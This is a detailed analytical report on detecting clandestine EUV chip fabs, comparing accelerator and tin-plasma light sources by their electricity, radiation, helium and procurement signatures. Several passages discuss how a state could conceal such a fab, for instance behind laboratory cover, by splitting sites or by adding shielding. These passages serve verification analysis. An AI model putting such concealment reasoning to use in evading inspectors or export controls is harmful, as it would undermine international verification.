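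An accelerator ring can be small enough to travel by lorry. *Recent Developments in Helios Compact Synchrotrons*, by Anderson, Crosland and colleagues, says the Helios ring measures 6 metres by 2 and weighs about 25 tonnes. *Report on Helios* (1992), by Anderson, Wilson and colleagues, describes how its maker, Oxford Instruments, got it working in England and then shipped it whole. In one day the company packed the ring, loaded it onto a lorry and drove it to a ferry in Liverpool. It reached East Fishkill two weeks later, and satellite images of the delivery would have shown little more than a lorry. The ring was storing electrons two months after it arrived, because an advance party had spent months preparing the site.

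However, a ring like Helios could not supply an EUV scanner. Oxford Instruments designed it for X-rays with a wavelength of around 0.84 nanometres. By the standard formula for synchrotron radiation, only about 7 of the 12,300 watts it emits fall in the narrow band that EUV mirrors reflect, and little more than 1 watt of that would leave through its 20 ports combined. The small reference fab needs about 100 watts at its scanner.

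Microbunching could in principle close that gap, but it needs a ring with gentle bends. Helios is so small because it has just two superconducting bending magnets, each turning the electrons through 180 degrees. In 2024 Deng and colleagues calculated that a 600 MeV ring storing 50-nanometre bunches would need at least 30 bending magnets. At about 3 metres per magnet, plus straight sections, the ring's circumference would be 100 to 120 metres. A ring that used strong focusing to squeeze its bunches to 4 nanometres would need 59 magnets and have a circumference of about 200 metres. The July 2026 design stores longer bunches and could probably use fewer bends, but its wigglers and lasers need long straight sections. A microbunching ring is therefore unlikely to fit on a lorry.

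### Electricity and heat

The electrons themselves give off surprisingly little power. The energy that each electron loses to its bending magnets in one lap is

U₀ = 88.5 × E⁴ / ρ

where U₀ is in thousands of electronvolts (keV), E is the electron's energy in billions of electronvolts, and ρ is the radius of the bend in metres. Multiplying U₀ by the beam current in amperes gives the power in kilowatts. For Helios, with an energy of 0.7, a radius of 0.519 metres and a current of 0.3 amperes, this comes to 12.3 kilowatts, exactly the figure Anderson and colleagues give. The Berlin ring's electrons lose about 7.5 keV a lap, so its full beam of 0.2 amperes gives off 1.5 kilowatts, less than an electric kettle.

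The equipment around the beam uses far more power. In late 2024 the Berlin ring's operators cut the demand of its radio-frequency transmitter by 45 kilowatts. According to a notice from the Adlershof science park, this saved about 10 per cent of the electricity used by the laboratory that houses the ring. The laboratory therefore draws around 450 kilowatts, some 300 times what the electrons give off. Magnets, pumps, cooling, ventilation and experiments account for much of the difference.

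Damping wigglers would make Tsinghua's rings lose more energy than they would with bending magnets alone. In the 2024 design, the wigglers raise each electron's loss from under 8 keV a lap to 341 keV, or 68 kilowatts for the whole beam. The walls of the radio-frequency cavities would absorb another 49 kilowatts. Deng and colleagues estimated that the complete ring would use several hundred kilowatts. The megawatt of stored laser light would add almost nothing to this, because they expect to feed the optical cavity with a laser of only about 100 watts.

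The July 2026 ring would probably need somewhat more. Its beam would lose about 100 kilowatts, nearly all of it in the wigglers. If the cavity walls took another 50, the radio-frequency system would have to supply 150 kilowatts. At the Swiss Light Source, a large research ring, such systems turn 44 to 56 per cent of their electricity into radio waves, according to PSI, which runs it. At that efficiency, the Tsinghua ring's system would draw around 300 kilowatts. Everything else might take 0.5 to 1 megawatt, based on scaling up from the Berlin laboratory, for a total of 0.8 to 1.3 megawatts.

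The table's figures for the two Shanghai rings that make their microbunches in a side loop come from the same method, and the figure for KEK's energy-recovery laser is KEK's own estimate. The shares are based on assumed loads of 10 to 20 megawatts for the small fab and 190 megawatts for the large one.

| Source | EUV power | Electricity | Share of small fab's load | Share of large fab's load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
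| SSMB ring, July 2026 | 1 kW | 0.8–1.3 MW | 4–13% | under 1% |
| Angular dispersion, 2025 | 0.2 kW | 2.5–3.5 MW | 12–35% | 1–2% |
| Angular dispersion, 2021 | 2.5 kW | 4–6 MW | 20–60% | 2–3% |
| Energy-recovery laser, KEK | over 10 kW | 7 MW | 35–70% | 4% |

These figures overstate the increase, because each accelerator would replace at least one plasma source. ASML's machine uses about 1.2 megawatts at full speed, almost as much as the SSMB ring. In the small fab, that machine would be idle most of the time and might average only a few hundred kilowatts, whereas a ring would use nearly full power day and night. The difference would be about a megawatt at most. The large fab's ten scanners would average more than 5 megawatts, so replacing their sources with KEK's laser would raise the fab's total by about 1 per cent.

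Only the accelerator designs that draw the most power would be noticeable from a small fab's power lines or cooling towers. Even then, the observer would have to know how much power the fab would use without an accelerator, because an extra 5 megawatts could just as easily come from a second production line.

### Shielding and stray radiation

Electrons that leave their path hit the vacuum pipe and produce gamma rays and neutrons, mostly while the injector is filling the ring. Ott estimated that about 99 per cent of the electrons sent to the Berlin ring would never join the stored beam. The ring therefore sits in a bunker whose walls and roof are 1 metre thick and partly made of extra-dense concrete, with strips of lead at beam height. Helios stood behind concrete walls several feet thick, according to Tech Monitor's *Oxford Instruments to deliver its synchrotron to IBM next month*.

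This shielding leaves little radiation to detect. Ott calculated that a spot just outside the ordinary concrete would receive 1.2 millisieverts a year, about half what people receive from natural sources. If the electrons strike the pipe 5 metres from that spot and the dose falls with the square of the distance, the dose at 100 metres would be around 0.003 millisieverts a year, which is too small to distinguish from natural variation in gamma radiation.

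Neutrons would be slightly easier to detect. They account for about five-sixths of the dose in Ott's figures, and few factories emit any. Ott expected the Berlin injector to run for only 400 hours a year, so the neutrons would come in bursts. During a burst, the neutron level 100 metres away might be at least 50% above the natural level, though this rough estimate ignores absorption in the air and in the outer building. A good neutron detector left near the fence for a few weeks might pick up a pattern. But the operator could cut the neutrons roughly tenfold by adding half a metre of concrete.

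The electrons in a ring 200 metres in circumference with a 600 MeV, half-ampere beam carry only about 200 joules, as much as a 100-watt bulb uses in two seconds. Other accelerators would produce much more radiation. A free-electron laser without energy recovery, even one small enough for the small fab, would continuously send up to 90 kilowatts of electrons into its beam dump. The dump would need much thicker shielding, and its metal and concrete would stay radioactive for years after the machine stopped, so a state that removed the laser before an inspection would have trouble removing the evidence.

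### Radio waves, foundations and helium

The radio-frequency system is in effect a powerful transmitter. The Berlin ring's system runs at 500 megahertz, and according to Anderson and colleagues, the tube powering the first Helios was a type used in television transmitters. The waves travel through closed metal pipes into closed cavities, so only a tiny part can escape. A receiver just outside the building might pick up a steady signal at a single frequency. But fabs already have many radio-frequency generators, which etching machines use to make plasma, and the operator could line the accelerator hall with metal to block the signal. A satellite would be unlikely to detect it.

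Accelerators and scanners both need floors that hardly move. At East Fishkill, IBM put the ring and all the lithography space on a single slab, which limited vibration to about half a micrometre (Lesoine and Leavey, 1998, *IBM advanced lithography facility*). An ordinary fab also has a heavy isolated floor, so a satellite image of a thick slab would not show which kind of plant was being built.

Liquid helium is a more telling sign, since most factories have no use for it. Helios needed it for its superconducting magnets, and IBM recaptured and reliquefied the gas to avoid spending $5,000 a day on fresh supplies. If that system failed, a 3,000-litre tank held enough for three days, and a tanker lorry could refill it. Tsinghua's wigglers would also be superconducting and need their own cooling, while KEK's laser would need a refrigeration plant drawing 3.2 megawatts. A plant of that size has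 large compressors and usually rows of gas tanks outdoors, which a satellite could see, though the tanks look like those at any site that stores compressed gas. Fabs also buy helium gas to cool wafers during etching, so a delivery of gas would be weaker evidence of an accelerator than a delivery of liquid.

### Buying the parts and finding the people

Nuclear specialists have already thought about how to control accelerators, because a powerful enough one can make material for bombs. *Nuclear Proliferation with Particle Accelerators* (Kemp, 2005) compares accelerators with small reactors, including ways to detect each. *Considerations for Export Control of Accelerators and Accelerator Components* (Roddy, 2024), a report for the US nuclear security agency, recommends considering new export controls on parts including high-power radio-frequency sources, the windows and one-way devices that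 carry their waves, superconducting accelerating structures, and magnets for rings above 120 MeV.

Roddy's list would catch only some of what an EUV source needs, because it targets machines that accelerate protons to make plutonium. One entry covers radio-frequency sources that supply more than 100 kilowatts continuously. The July 2026 ring would need about 150 kilowatts, but if it had three cavities, as in the 2024 design, each could use a 50-kilowatt amplifier, which is below the limit. The entry for superconducting structures specifies protons and deuterons, so it might not cover cavities for electrons either. The list also omits superconducting wigglers, undulators and laser cavities, the most distinctive parts of an SSMB ring. A watch list can easily miss a method it wasn't designed to cover, as happened with Iraq's magnetic separators for uranium.

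Even a better list would help only if the buyer had to import the parts. According to Li, Tsinghua had built and tested its own prototype of one accelerating device by early 2022. That October, Deng (2022) reported in *High-Power SSMB-EUV Source Development at Tsinghua University* that a laser cavity there held a few tens of kilowatts. The long-term goal was a megawatt. China's accelerator laboratories can also buy magnets and radio-frequency equipment from domestic firms. To learn of these purchases, a foreign agency would need sources inside those firms, as it would for domestic lithography machines.

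People may be easier to track than parts, at least while the accelerator is under construction. Li recorded a little over 80 participants from 20 institutes at the first international workshop on SSMB light sources, in December 2021. In a field that small, colleagues would notice if several people stopped publishing and moved to the same town. Running the finished machine takes fewer specialists. IBM's newest technician, who had never worked with a synchrotron, could store a beam unaided after about two weeks of training, though fuller training took several months. Lesoine and Leavey add that the ring often ran unattended overnight and at weekends and was available about 99 per cent of the time.

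The table sorts these signs by where an observer would have to be.

| Sign | From orbit | On site or at the fence | Through suppliers or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring hall | an ordinary-looking building | unmistakable from inside | builders |
| Linac of about 200 m | a long building or a trench | unmistakable from inside | builders |
| Added electricity | only for the largest designs, and ambiguous | meters | grid company |
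| Neutrons | no | perhaps, during injection | radiation-safety staff |
| Radio waves | very unlikely | perhaps, close to the building | makers of amplifiers |
| Isolated foundations | only during construction, and ambiguous | yes, but normal for a fab | builders |
| Helium plant | perhaps, from outdoor tanks | compressors and tankers | gas suppliers |
| Wigglers and laser cavities | no | unmistakable | makers and specialists |

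An accelerator would help an inspector identify a fab much more than it would help a satellite analyst. Few people could mistake a ring of magnets in a concrete vault for ordinary factory equipment, whereas an unfamiliar plasma source might pass for some other vacuum machine. But the verifier would first have to choose the right building to inspect.

### Too large for a small fab

Accelerators suit large fabs because one machine can serve many scanners. Tech Monitor reported that Helios could supply about 16 exposure tools, and Semiconductor Digest's *Oxford upgrades synchrotron x-ray source* (1997) put the figure for its successor at 20. Tsinghua also plans to supply several scanners from one ring.

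IBM's source at East Fishkill was much bigger than the lithography it served. Most of the building housed the source, its supporting equipment and an experimental area, while the cleanroom took up only 280 of about 4,600 square metres. The ring could feed up to 22 beamlines, but IBM began with two exposure machines that managed at most four wafers an hour. The imbalance would be smaller in a production fab, because IBM's building was a development centre attached to a larger plant and had room to expand.

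A 1-kilowatt SSMB ring would deliver about 460 watts to its scanners, enough for about 170 exposures an hour. At 14 EUV layers per wafer, it could supply a fab making nearly 9,000 wafers a month, compared with 2,000 at the small reference fab. On the same assumptions, a 10-kilowatt energy-recovery laser could supply one making about 90,000.

The designers could not shrink the ring much to suit the small fab, which would need only about a fifth of its light. Output depends on the square of the current, so slightly less than half the current would be enough. But the electrons would need the same energy to emit at 13.5 nanometres, and their bunches would need the same gentle bends. The hall, magnets, lasers and shielding would therefore stay much the same, and the lower current would save little more than a tenth of the electricity.

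The ring would be easiest to hide beside the large fab, where it would add under 1 per cent to the electricity load and about 5 per cent to the footprint, but that fab would already be conspicuous. At the small fab, the ring could make up as much as a third of the combined footprint. A secret programme might accept this, since it would not have to justify a half-idle accelerator to shareholders. It would still need more builders, specialists and unusual parts than a programme with a compact source, and any of these could reveal the programme.

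A state could also build a fab sized to match its ring's capacity. At 2,800 kilowatt-hours a wafer, the figure used for the reference fabs, making 9,000 wafers a month would take about 34 megawatts, and the ring would account for only 2 to 4 per cent of that. But the fab would be several times the size of the small one and would need more chemical deliveries and staff and produce more waste water.

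### The "lithography factory" of 2023

In September 2023, many Chinese internet users came to believe that the country was building a chip factory around an accelerator. Huawei had just released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, and the public was eager for another breakthrough. Asia Times described viral articles and videos claiming that Tsinghua had made breakthroughs in SSMB, a technology that could provide an EUV source several times more powerful than ASML's. Some called the future machine a "lithographic cannon". One columnist argued that China could build a lithography factory even if it couldn't make a lithography machine, and linked the idea to a project in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing.

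The story grew out of a real meeting in February 2023, when Zhilong Pan of Tsinghua met officials and academics from Hebei, the province around Xiong'an, to discuss an SSMB source for EUV. Asia Times reported that they were looking for a site there. Looking for a site is a much earlier step than building, but the viral posts included a photograph of a large construction project that seemed to show building had begun.

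The photograph actually showed the High Energy Photon Source, a research synchrotron in Huairou, a district in northern Beijing about 150 kilometres from Xiong'an. The China Electronics Engineering Design Institute, which had worked on the project, identified it on 18 September, as Fan reported in *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine Plant* (2023). Construction began in 2019, and the synchrotron is designed to produce X-rays for studying the structure of matter.

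The institute, a Chinese engineering body, might have had reasons to deny a secret project, so its denial alone would not settle the question. But the site is easy to check. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *High Energy Photon Source* (2025) compares the buildings' shape to a magnifying glass, which anyone can look for in a satellite image. Huairou Science City's *High Energy Photon Source (HEPS)* (2024) lists a site of 976 mu, or about 65 hectares, and 124,780 square metres of buildings. The ring's circumference is about 1,360 metres, roughly nine times what Tsinghua was proposing for SSMB, and its electrons have ten times the energy. A physicist shown the dimensions would have doubted the story at once.

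The claim kept spreading after the correction. In a Caixin essay, *China’s Chipmaking Breakthrough Too Good to Be True* (2023), a science writer said on 23 September that the principle was real but at least 15 to 20 years from practical use. Yet *China’s new Great Leap Forward*, on the Dutch technology site IO+, presented the Xiong'an factory as already under way. The claim returned in another form in May 2025. In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, Hutcheson (2025) quoted a social media post that called the High Energy Photon Source an "EUV mega source", and wondered whether the excitement was another case of media reports going beyond the facts.

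Professional analysts would probably have avoided this mistake, since they have maps, better images and physicists to consult. But the episode shows how an open laboratory can lead to a false accusation. A verifier with a limited number of challenge inspections could waste one on such a site, and a government wrongly accused in public might become less willing to allow the next inspection.

### Whether a laboratory could serve as cover

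A real lithography source could also be mistaken for a laboratory. A declared research centre has good reasons to own concrete bunkers, helium tanks and powerful radio-frequency equipment, and its staff can order wigglers without having to justify the purchase to outsiders. The same equipment can be used for lithography or research. IBM bought the first Helios for lithography, and the National University of Singapore bought the second for a research centre. In 1991 Physics Today reported that Japan and Germany had built compact rings specifically for X-ray lithography, and it listed government bodies and a university among the owners of similar machines in the United States.

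Li's plan for Tsinghua's proposed facility included three beamlines for research on EUV light and EUV lithography. A foreign visitor could have confirmed that the facility matched this description and still not known whether the university planned to print test patterns or chips.

There are few large accelerators to hide among, which weakens this cover. China has at least four openly declared storage rings that produce light for research, two in Beijing and one each in Hefei and Shanghai. It also has free-electron lasers in Dalian and Shanghai, and several more light sources under construction, including SHINE. The Hefei ring, at about 66 metres in circumference and 800 MeV, is the closest in scale to an SSMB source. These facilities publish papers and invite outside researchers to use their beams, so a new one that did neither would stand out.

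In the earlier example of 300 factories, a flagged site had only a one in 18 chance of being the secret fab. If a country instead had ten large accelerator sites, one of which secretly printed chips, an equally good test would flag the secret fab 90 per cent of the time and each of the other nine sites 5 per cent of the time. A flagged site would then have about a two in three chance of being the secret fab. Analysts could also simply ask to visit all ten. This advantage disappears if the state puts its accelerator in a plain industrial hall and never admits to having one, because analysts would then have to search all 300 factories again.

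Laboratories may provide better cover for purchases than for buildings. If several light sources are under construction, a supplier may be making hundreds of magnets and dozens of amplifiers for them, and could divert some to a secret project. To detect this, investigators would have to match each order to a finished machine, which is difficult without seeing the laboratories' accounts.

A fab that used a laboratory's light would still need space for the other steps of chipmaking. It could be in a separate building on the same campus, because the beam from an SSMB ring spreads so little that a vacuum pipe could carry it several hundred metres. That building would need the usual etching machines, gas supplies and acid treatment, which would look out of place beside a physics laboratory.

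The state could instead leave the rest of the fab elsewhere and move the wafers. IBM at first did something similar over a short distance, exposing wafers in its accelerator building and coating and developing them in the neighbouring plant. For the small reference fab, 2,000 wafers a month with 14 EUV layers each means 28,000 wafer trips to the laboratory a month, or about 37 boxes of 25 wafers a day, which one or two lorries could carry. Each trip would risk contamination and damage, and the laboratory would need its own machines to coat and develop the resist, because some resists deteriorate if they wait too long after exposure. But neither site would look like a complete advanced fab, so an inspector at the laboratory would have to ask why a physics experiment received more than 900 wafers a day.

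## Plasma light sources driven by lasers and discharges

An EUV source small enough to stand beside a scanner needs no separate hall, concrete vault or helium plant. ASML's source is already that small, and Chinese groups are developing two variants of it. One replaces ASML's carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state laser, which makes its light in a crystal instead of a gas. In the other, laser-assisted discharge plasma (LDP), a small laser vaporises tin and an electric current heats the vapour. No publicly reported result for either variant comes close to the power of ASML's source, but about a sixth of that power would be enough for the small reference fab.

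### How ASML's source works

ASML's method, laser-produced plasma (LPP), has four steps:

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, about 25 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. The latest commercial sources fire 60,000 a second, so the droplets are just over a millimetre apart.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, which gives the next pulse a wider target.
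3. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser, with a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, turns the pancake into a plasma some 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The tin atoms lose roughly 8 to 14 electrons each and emit strongly around 13.5 nanometres.
4. A curved collector mirror gathers the light and focuses it through a small opening, called the intermediate focus, into the scanner.

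Hydrogen flows through the chamber to slow the flying tin and help keep the collector clean. The collector still degrades, so the operator has to replace it regularly.

According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, this source produced 1 watt of EUV in the first prototype machine in 2010, and chipmakers could start volume production only when it reached 250 watts in 2018. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that the strongest source in industrial use now supplies 600 watts. ASML first demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025, partly by raising the droplet rate to 100,000 a second.

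### From the wall socket to the wafer

The carbon dioxide laser draws close to 1 megawatt of electricity and turns only about 3 per cent of it into light, according to *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues, 2026). That implies about 30 kilowatts of laser light, which agrees with the output reported by the laser's German manufacturer, TRUMPF.

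The plasma then converts 6 or 7 per cent of the laser light into EUV within the narrow band that the mirrors reflect, a share called the conversion efficiency. At 6 per cent, the plasma emits 1,800 watts of useful light. If 600 watts of this reach the intermediate focus, the other two-thirds must be lost at the collector and in the hydrogen.

The scanner's mirrors absorb most of the rest. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, assumes that each of ten mirrors reflects 65 per cent of the light, so 1.3 per cent survives. At 70 per cent, 3 per cent would survive. The mask is also a mirror and absorbs more of the light.

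These figures can be checked against the light the resist needs. A typical dose is 30 millijoules per square centimetre, or about 21 joules for a whole wafer. At 220 wafers an hour, the resist needs an average of 1.3 watts.

| Stage | Power remaining | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the laser | 1,000 kW | |
| Laser light | 30 kW | 3% |
| Useful EUV at the plasma | 1,800 W | 6% |
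| EUV at the intermediate focus | 600 W | 33% |
| After ten mirrors | 8 W | 1.3% |
| After the mask | 5 W | 65% |
| Average reaching the resist | 1.3 W | about 25% |

The last loss comes largely from the time the scanner spends moving and aligning wafers. Overall, about a millionth of the electricity ends up in the resist. Better optics can therefore offset a weak laser or an inefficient plasma, so a competitor does not have to match ASML at every stage.

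### Replacing the carbon dioxide laser

Solid-state lasers are more compact than carbon dioxide lasers and waste less electricity. Nagahama and colleagues give an efficiency of 10 to 15 per cent for those with a wavelength of 2 micrometres. Their disadvantage is that shorter wavelengths penetrate further into the plasma. Laser light can travel through a plasma only up to a critical density of electrons:

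n ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ / λ²

where n is the number of electrons per cubic centimetre and λ is the wavelength in micrometres. A 1-micrometre laser can therefore heat plasma about 100 times denser than a carbon dioxide laser can. Dense plasma reabsorbs some of its own EUV and spreads the remainder over more wavelengths. In Nagahama and colleagues' measurements, 8 per cent of the emission between 6.4 and 22 nanometres fell in the useful band with a 2-micrometre laser, but only 4 per cent with a 1-micrometre one.

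The best-known Chinese work on this variant is by a group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. The group's leader, Lin Nan, used to be ASML's head of light-source technology, according to TrendForce (2025). Zhang (2025) reported in April 2025 that the group had developed an EUV source driven by solid-state lasers. Its published conversion efficiency was 3.42 per cent, a little over half of ASML's.

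That measurement is encouraging, but it came from a 1-micrometre laser striking solid tin. A production source would need to hit tens of thousands of separate droplets a second for months, and conversion efficiency does not show whether the laser, droplets and collector would last.

Other groups have found ways to get more light from each pulse. Nagahama and colleagues split one 2-micrometre laser beam in two and struck the same face of a flat tin target from two angles at once, which raised the efficiency from 2.6 to 3.6 per cent for the same total energy. Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, used a weak pulse to blow a thin cloud of tin off a foil, then heated the cloud with a 1-micrometre laser. The cloud emitted up to 35 per cent more useful light than the foil alone. They add that the efficiency such lasers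 have so far achieved is less than 30 per cent of what theory predicts, so there may be plenty of room for improvement.

Laser power is a harder problem. If the collector again passed on a third of the light, a laser source with an efficiency of 3.42 per cent would need about 53 kilowatts of laser power to supply 600 watts at the intermediate focus. The small fab's 100 watts would take about 9 kilowatts. Nagahama and colleagues cite 270 watts as the highest average power that a 2-micrometre laser of this type has reached. In July 2026, *全新散热路线，超快激光关键设备实现国产化突破* (李, 2026) reported that a Chinese institute in Xi'an had built a solid-state laser, similar to a TRUMPF product, with an output of more than 200 watts. Its pulses last only picoseconds, compared with 20 nanoseconds for Nagahama and colleagues' laser, so it is better evidence of China's skill with lasers than of a source ready for a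 fab.

### Langdao's 15-watt prototype

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a complete LPP source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces the company, founded in 2024, to a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. Its product page lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). Staff at the fair said that 90 per cent of the source was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away.

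Langdao's 15 watts is a fortieth of ASML's 600, but the figures may not be comparable, because the product page does not specify where Langdao measured its light. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the conversion efficiency as above 2 per cent. At exactly 2 per cent, a 1,000-watt laser would produce 20 watts at the plasma, and the collector would have to pass on three-quarters of that to deliver 15, more than twice the share estimated for ASML's source. Either the efficiency is well above 2 per cent or Langdao measured the light near the plasma, in which case only about 5 watts might reach a scanner.

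The specifications also do not identify the type of laser Langdao uses. An efficiency slightly above 2 per cent would be poor for a carbon dioxide laser but ordinary for a solid-state one, which weakly suggests that the laser is solid-state.

Korean specialists quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within ten years. They suspect that the announcement was partly meant to attract funding and to show Washington that its export controls don't work. Those motives wouldn't make the source any less real. Langdao is also developing a more powerful model, which HardverFokusz.hu describes as past the proof-of-principle stage. ASML took about eight years to get from 1 watt to 250, so three to five years for a production source looks optimistic, even with ASML's example to follow.

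### Heating tin with an electric discharge

A discharge source puts most of its energy into the tin as electric current, avoiding the losses of a large laser. Two metal discs rotate with their lower edges in baths of liquid tin, which coats them with a fresh film. A small laser pulse vaporises a spot of tin on one disc. The vapour bridges the gap between the discs, and capacitors send thousands of amperes through it. The current's magnetic field squeezes the vapour into a thin, hot column that emits EUV.

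*Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021) explains that a discharge can heat a solid or liquid target only if a laser first vaporises it and strips off some of its electrons. The laser is necessary because a gap in a vacuum contains nothing to carry the current.

The plasma forms within millimetres of the discs, which causes the method's two main problems. The discs absorb a lot of heat, and each spark throws out droplets and fast ions that would quickly coat or erode a mirror. Designers therefore put thin metal foils between the plasma and the collector, which catch much of the debris but also block some of the light. More frequent sparks produce more EUV but also more heat and debris, and the discs have to turn faster to present fresh tin each time. In ASML's source, the plasma forms well away from any solid part, and a new tin droplet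 replaces each one the laser destroys.

ASML chose lasers because they seemed likely to need less downtime for maintenance and could scale to higher power. Only one EUV scanner ever shipped with a discharge source, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. It went to imec, a Belgian research centre, in 2011. Discharge sources are still used in inspection machines, which look for defects and need much less light.

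### What Harbin and Huawei have shown

Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology, in north-east China, have developed a discharge source that emits at 13.5 nanometres, according to TrendForce (2025), which cites a January 2025 report in the South China Morning Post. The work won a prize in a provincial innovation contest. The prize is reasonable evidence that the source exists, but not that it has enough power or endurance to print chips.

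The claims about Huawei are much weaker. In March 2025, posts on Chinese social media described a complete EUV scanner with a discharge source under test at a Huawei site in Dongguan, with trial production due in the third quarter of that year. News sites repeated the story, but no public evidence of wafers printed on such a machine had appeared by December 2026. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen, which Huawei helped coordinate, is far better documented, though it had not made working chips either.

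Hutcheson argued in TechInsights' newsletter that China had only a light source, not a lithography tool, and that the source was a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. If so, it supplied roughly 30 watts. Hutcheson is an experienced analyst but does not seem to have had access to the machine.

People sometimes mistake inspecting chips for printing them. A spokesman for Hefei Lumiverse Technology said that a client had used its EUV source to produce 14-nanometre chips, according to a news report copied to SemiWiki, an industry forum. The person who posted the report suspected that the client had used the source to inspect the chips.

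### Size and electricity at equal power

If each variant could deliver ASML's 600 watts, the solid-state laser would need 350 to 530 kilowatts of electricity to emit 53 kilowatts of light, assuming 1-micrometre lasers are as efficient as 2-micrometre ones. If 2 per cent of the discharge energy becomes useful EUV and a fifth of this gets past the foils and the collector, the discharge would take 150 kilowatts, and power-supply losses might raise this to about 200. That is less than either laser needs, but much of it would heat two small discs, which is why nobody has built a discharge source this powerful.

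The rest of the scanner uses around 200 kilowatts, judging by the difference between the whole machine's consumption and the laser's. The floor areas in the table are rough allowances, and the cleanroom figure is the one already used for the reference fabs. ASML's NXE:3400B alone is about 12 metres long, according to SemiWiki. ASML's laser weighs over 17 tonnes, and chipmakers usually put the laser on the floor below the scanner.

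| Per scanner, at 600 W | Carbon dioxide laser | Solid-state laser | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser light or discharge power | 30 kW | 53 kW | 150 kW |
| Electricity for the source | 1 MW | 0.35–0.53 MW | about 0.2 MW |
| Electricity for the whole scanner | 1.2 MW | 0.55–0.75 MW | about 0.4 MW |
| Cleanroom | 200 m² | 200 m² | 200 m² |
| Floor below | about 100 m² | 50–100 m² | about 50 m² |

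*Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-µm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas*, a 2021 paper on solid-state lasers, gives a more cautious estimate of the savings, in which a solid-state source with a conversion efficiency of 3 per cent might only match the overall efficiency of a carbon dioxide laser source. Even the larger savings in the table would be hard to notice from outside. Replacing ten ASML sources in the large fab would cut its load of about 190 megawatts by 3 to 4 per cent at most, and in the small fab the saving would be well under a megawatt.

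### How many weak sources would be enough

A state that cannot build a strong source could use several weak ones. The table assumes that exposures rise in proportion to power and that every machine runs continuously.

| Power at the scanner | Exposures an hour | Machines in the small fab | Machines in the large fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W (ASML) | 220 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 W | 37 | 1–2 | 26 |
| 30 W (Hutcheson's estimate) | 11 | 4 | 88 |
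| 15 W (Langdao, if measured at the scanner) | 5.5 | 7–8 | 175 |

In practice a fab would need about twice as many, to allow for repairs and waiting time. With 15-watt sources, the large fab would need around 350 scanners. That is more than the 314 EUV machines ASML has in operation worldwide, according to a company document described by Asia Times. The 350 scanners would also fill about 70,000 square metres, more than the fab's entire cleanroom.

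The small fab would need about 15 such scanners. They would enlarge its cleanroom by a third to two-thirds and add perhaps 3 megawatts to its electrical load of 10 to 20 megawatts. An outsider would probably not recognise the difference, because the cleanroom size and load would still be normal for an ordinary chip plant. By contrast, a single accelerator, whether a storage ring or a free-electron laser, supplies far more light than a small fab can use.

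Optics would be a greater obstacle than space. Each weak source would normally need its own scanner with a set of extremely precise mirrors, and China has yet to show that it can make even one set good enough for production. Several plasmas could in principle feed a single scanner, but combining their output would require extra mirrors and lose some of the light.

A scanner with fewer mirrors would reduce the power needed much more. Shintake proposes one with two mirrors in the projector and two to illuminate the mask. If each mirror reflects 65 per cent of the light, four mirrors deliver 18 per cent of it, 13 times as much as ten do. Shintake calculates that a 20-watt source would then be enough for 100 wafers an hour. On that basis, a 15-watt source could support 75 wafers an hour, about twice what the small fab needs.

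This scanner exists only as a design. Its numerical aperture of 0.2 limits it to lines about 24 nanometres wide, so a fab would still have to split the densest layers of an advanced chip into two exposures. Its image is 20 millimetres wide, compared with 26 on a standard scanner, so a state would have to assemble the largest AI processors from smaller chips. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) shows that researchers were still working on the idea in September 2026. If someone built such a scanner, a light source much weaker than ASML's could be enough for a secret fab with one machine.

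### Which clues disappear and which remain

One of the best ways of finding an EUV fab is through ASML's knowledge of where its machines are, but this wouldn't help find a Chinese scanner with a Chinese plasma source. In 2026, American officials suspected that an ASML machine had reached China, though Asia Times notes that they declined to disclose any evidence. ASML then circulated a document stating that none of its 314 operating machines or 26 decommissioned ones was there. It added that it can automatically detect when a machine loses its connection, and that customers can't move one without its help.

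A foreign agency could still trace the source's developers and suppliers inside China through patents, exhibitions, investors and job advertisements, at least until the government told them to stop publishing. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* describes the domestic suppliers available to Langdao, including an optics institute in Changchun for the collector mirror and its reflective coating, and makers of vacuum systems and pumps. TrendForce reports that Lin's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

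Tin purchases would reveal almost nothing, because a source running nonstop at 60,000 droplets a second would use only about 110 kilograms a year, and electronics factories buy tin for solder by the tonne. Orders for collector mirrors are more useful evidence, because few organisations can make the mirrors and every working source needs replacements. Steady orders would suggest production, while one or two mirrors might be for an experiment.

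Drive lasers are also worth watching, although solid-state ones would be harder to single out. The type ASML uses is a very large, unusual machine from one company, while a solid-state laser could consist of many smaller modules, with diodes and crystals similar to those in metal-cutting and welding lasers.

Companies that make EUV inspection equipment also have legitimate reasons to buy tin generators, vacuum chambers and collector mirrors. 快科技's *ASML的第二道防线被撕开缺口！国产量检测要用EUV了* (2026) lists five Chinese companies that are entering this market, including Langdao and a firm founded by Lin. An agency that treated every purchase of these parts as a sign of a secret fab would raise many false alarms.

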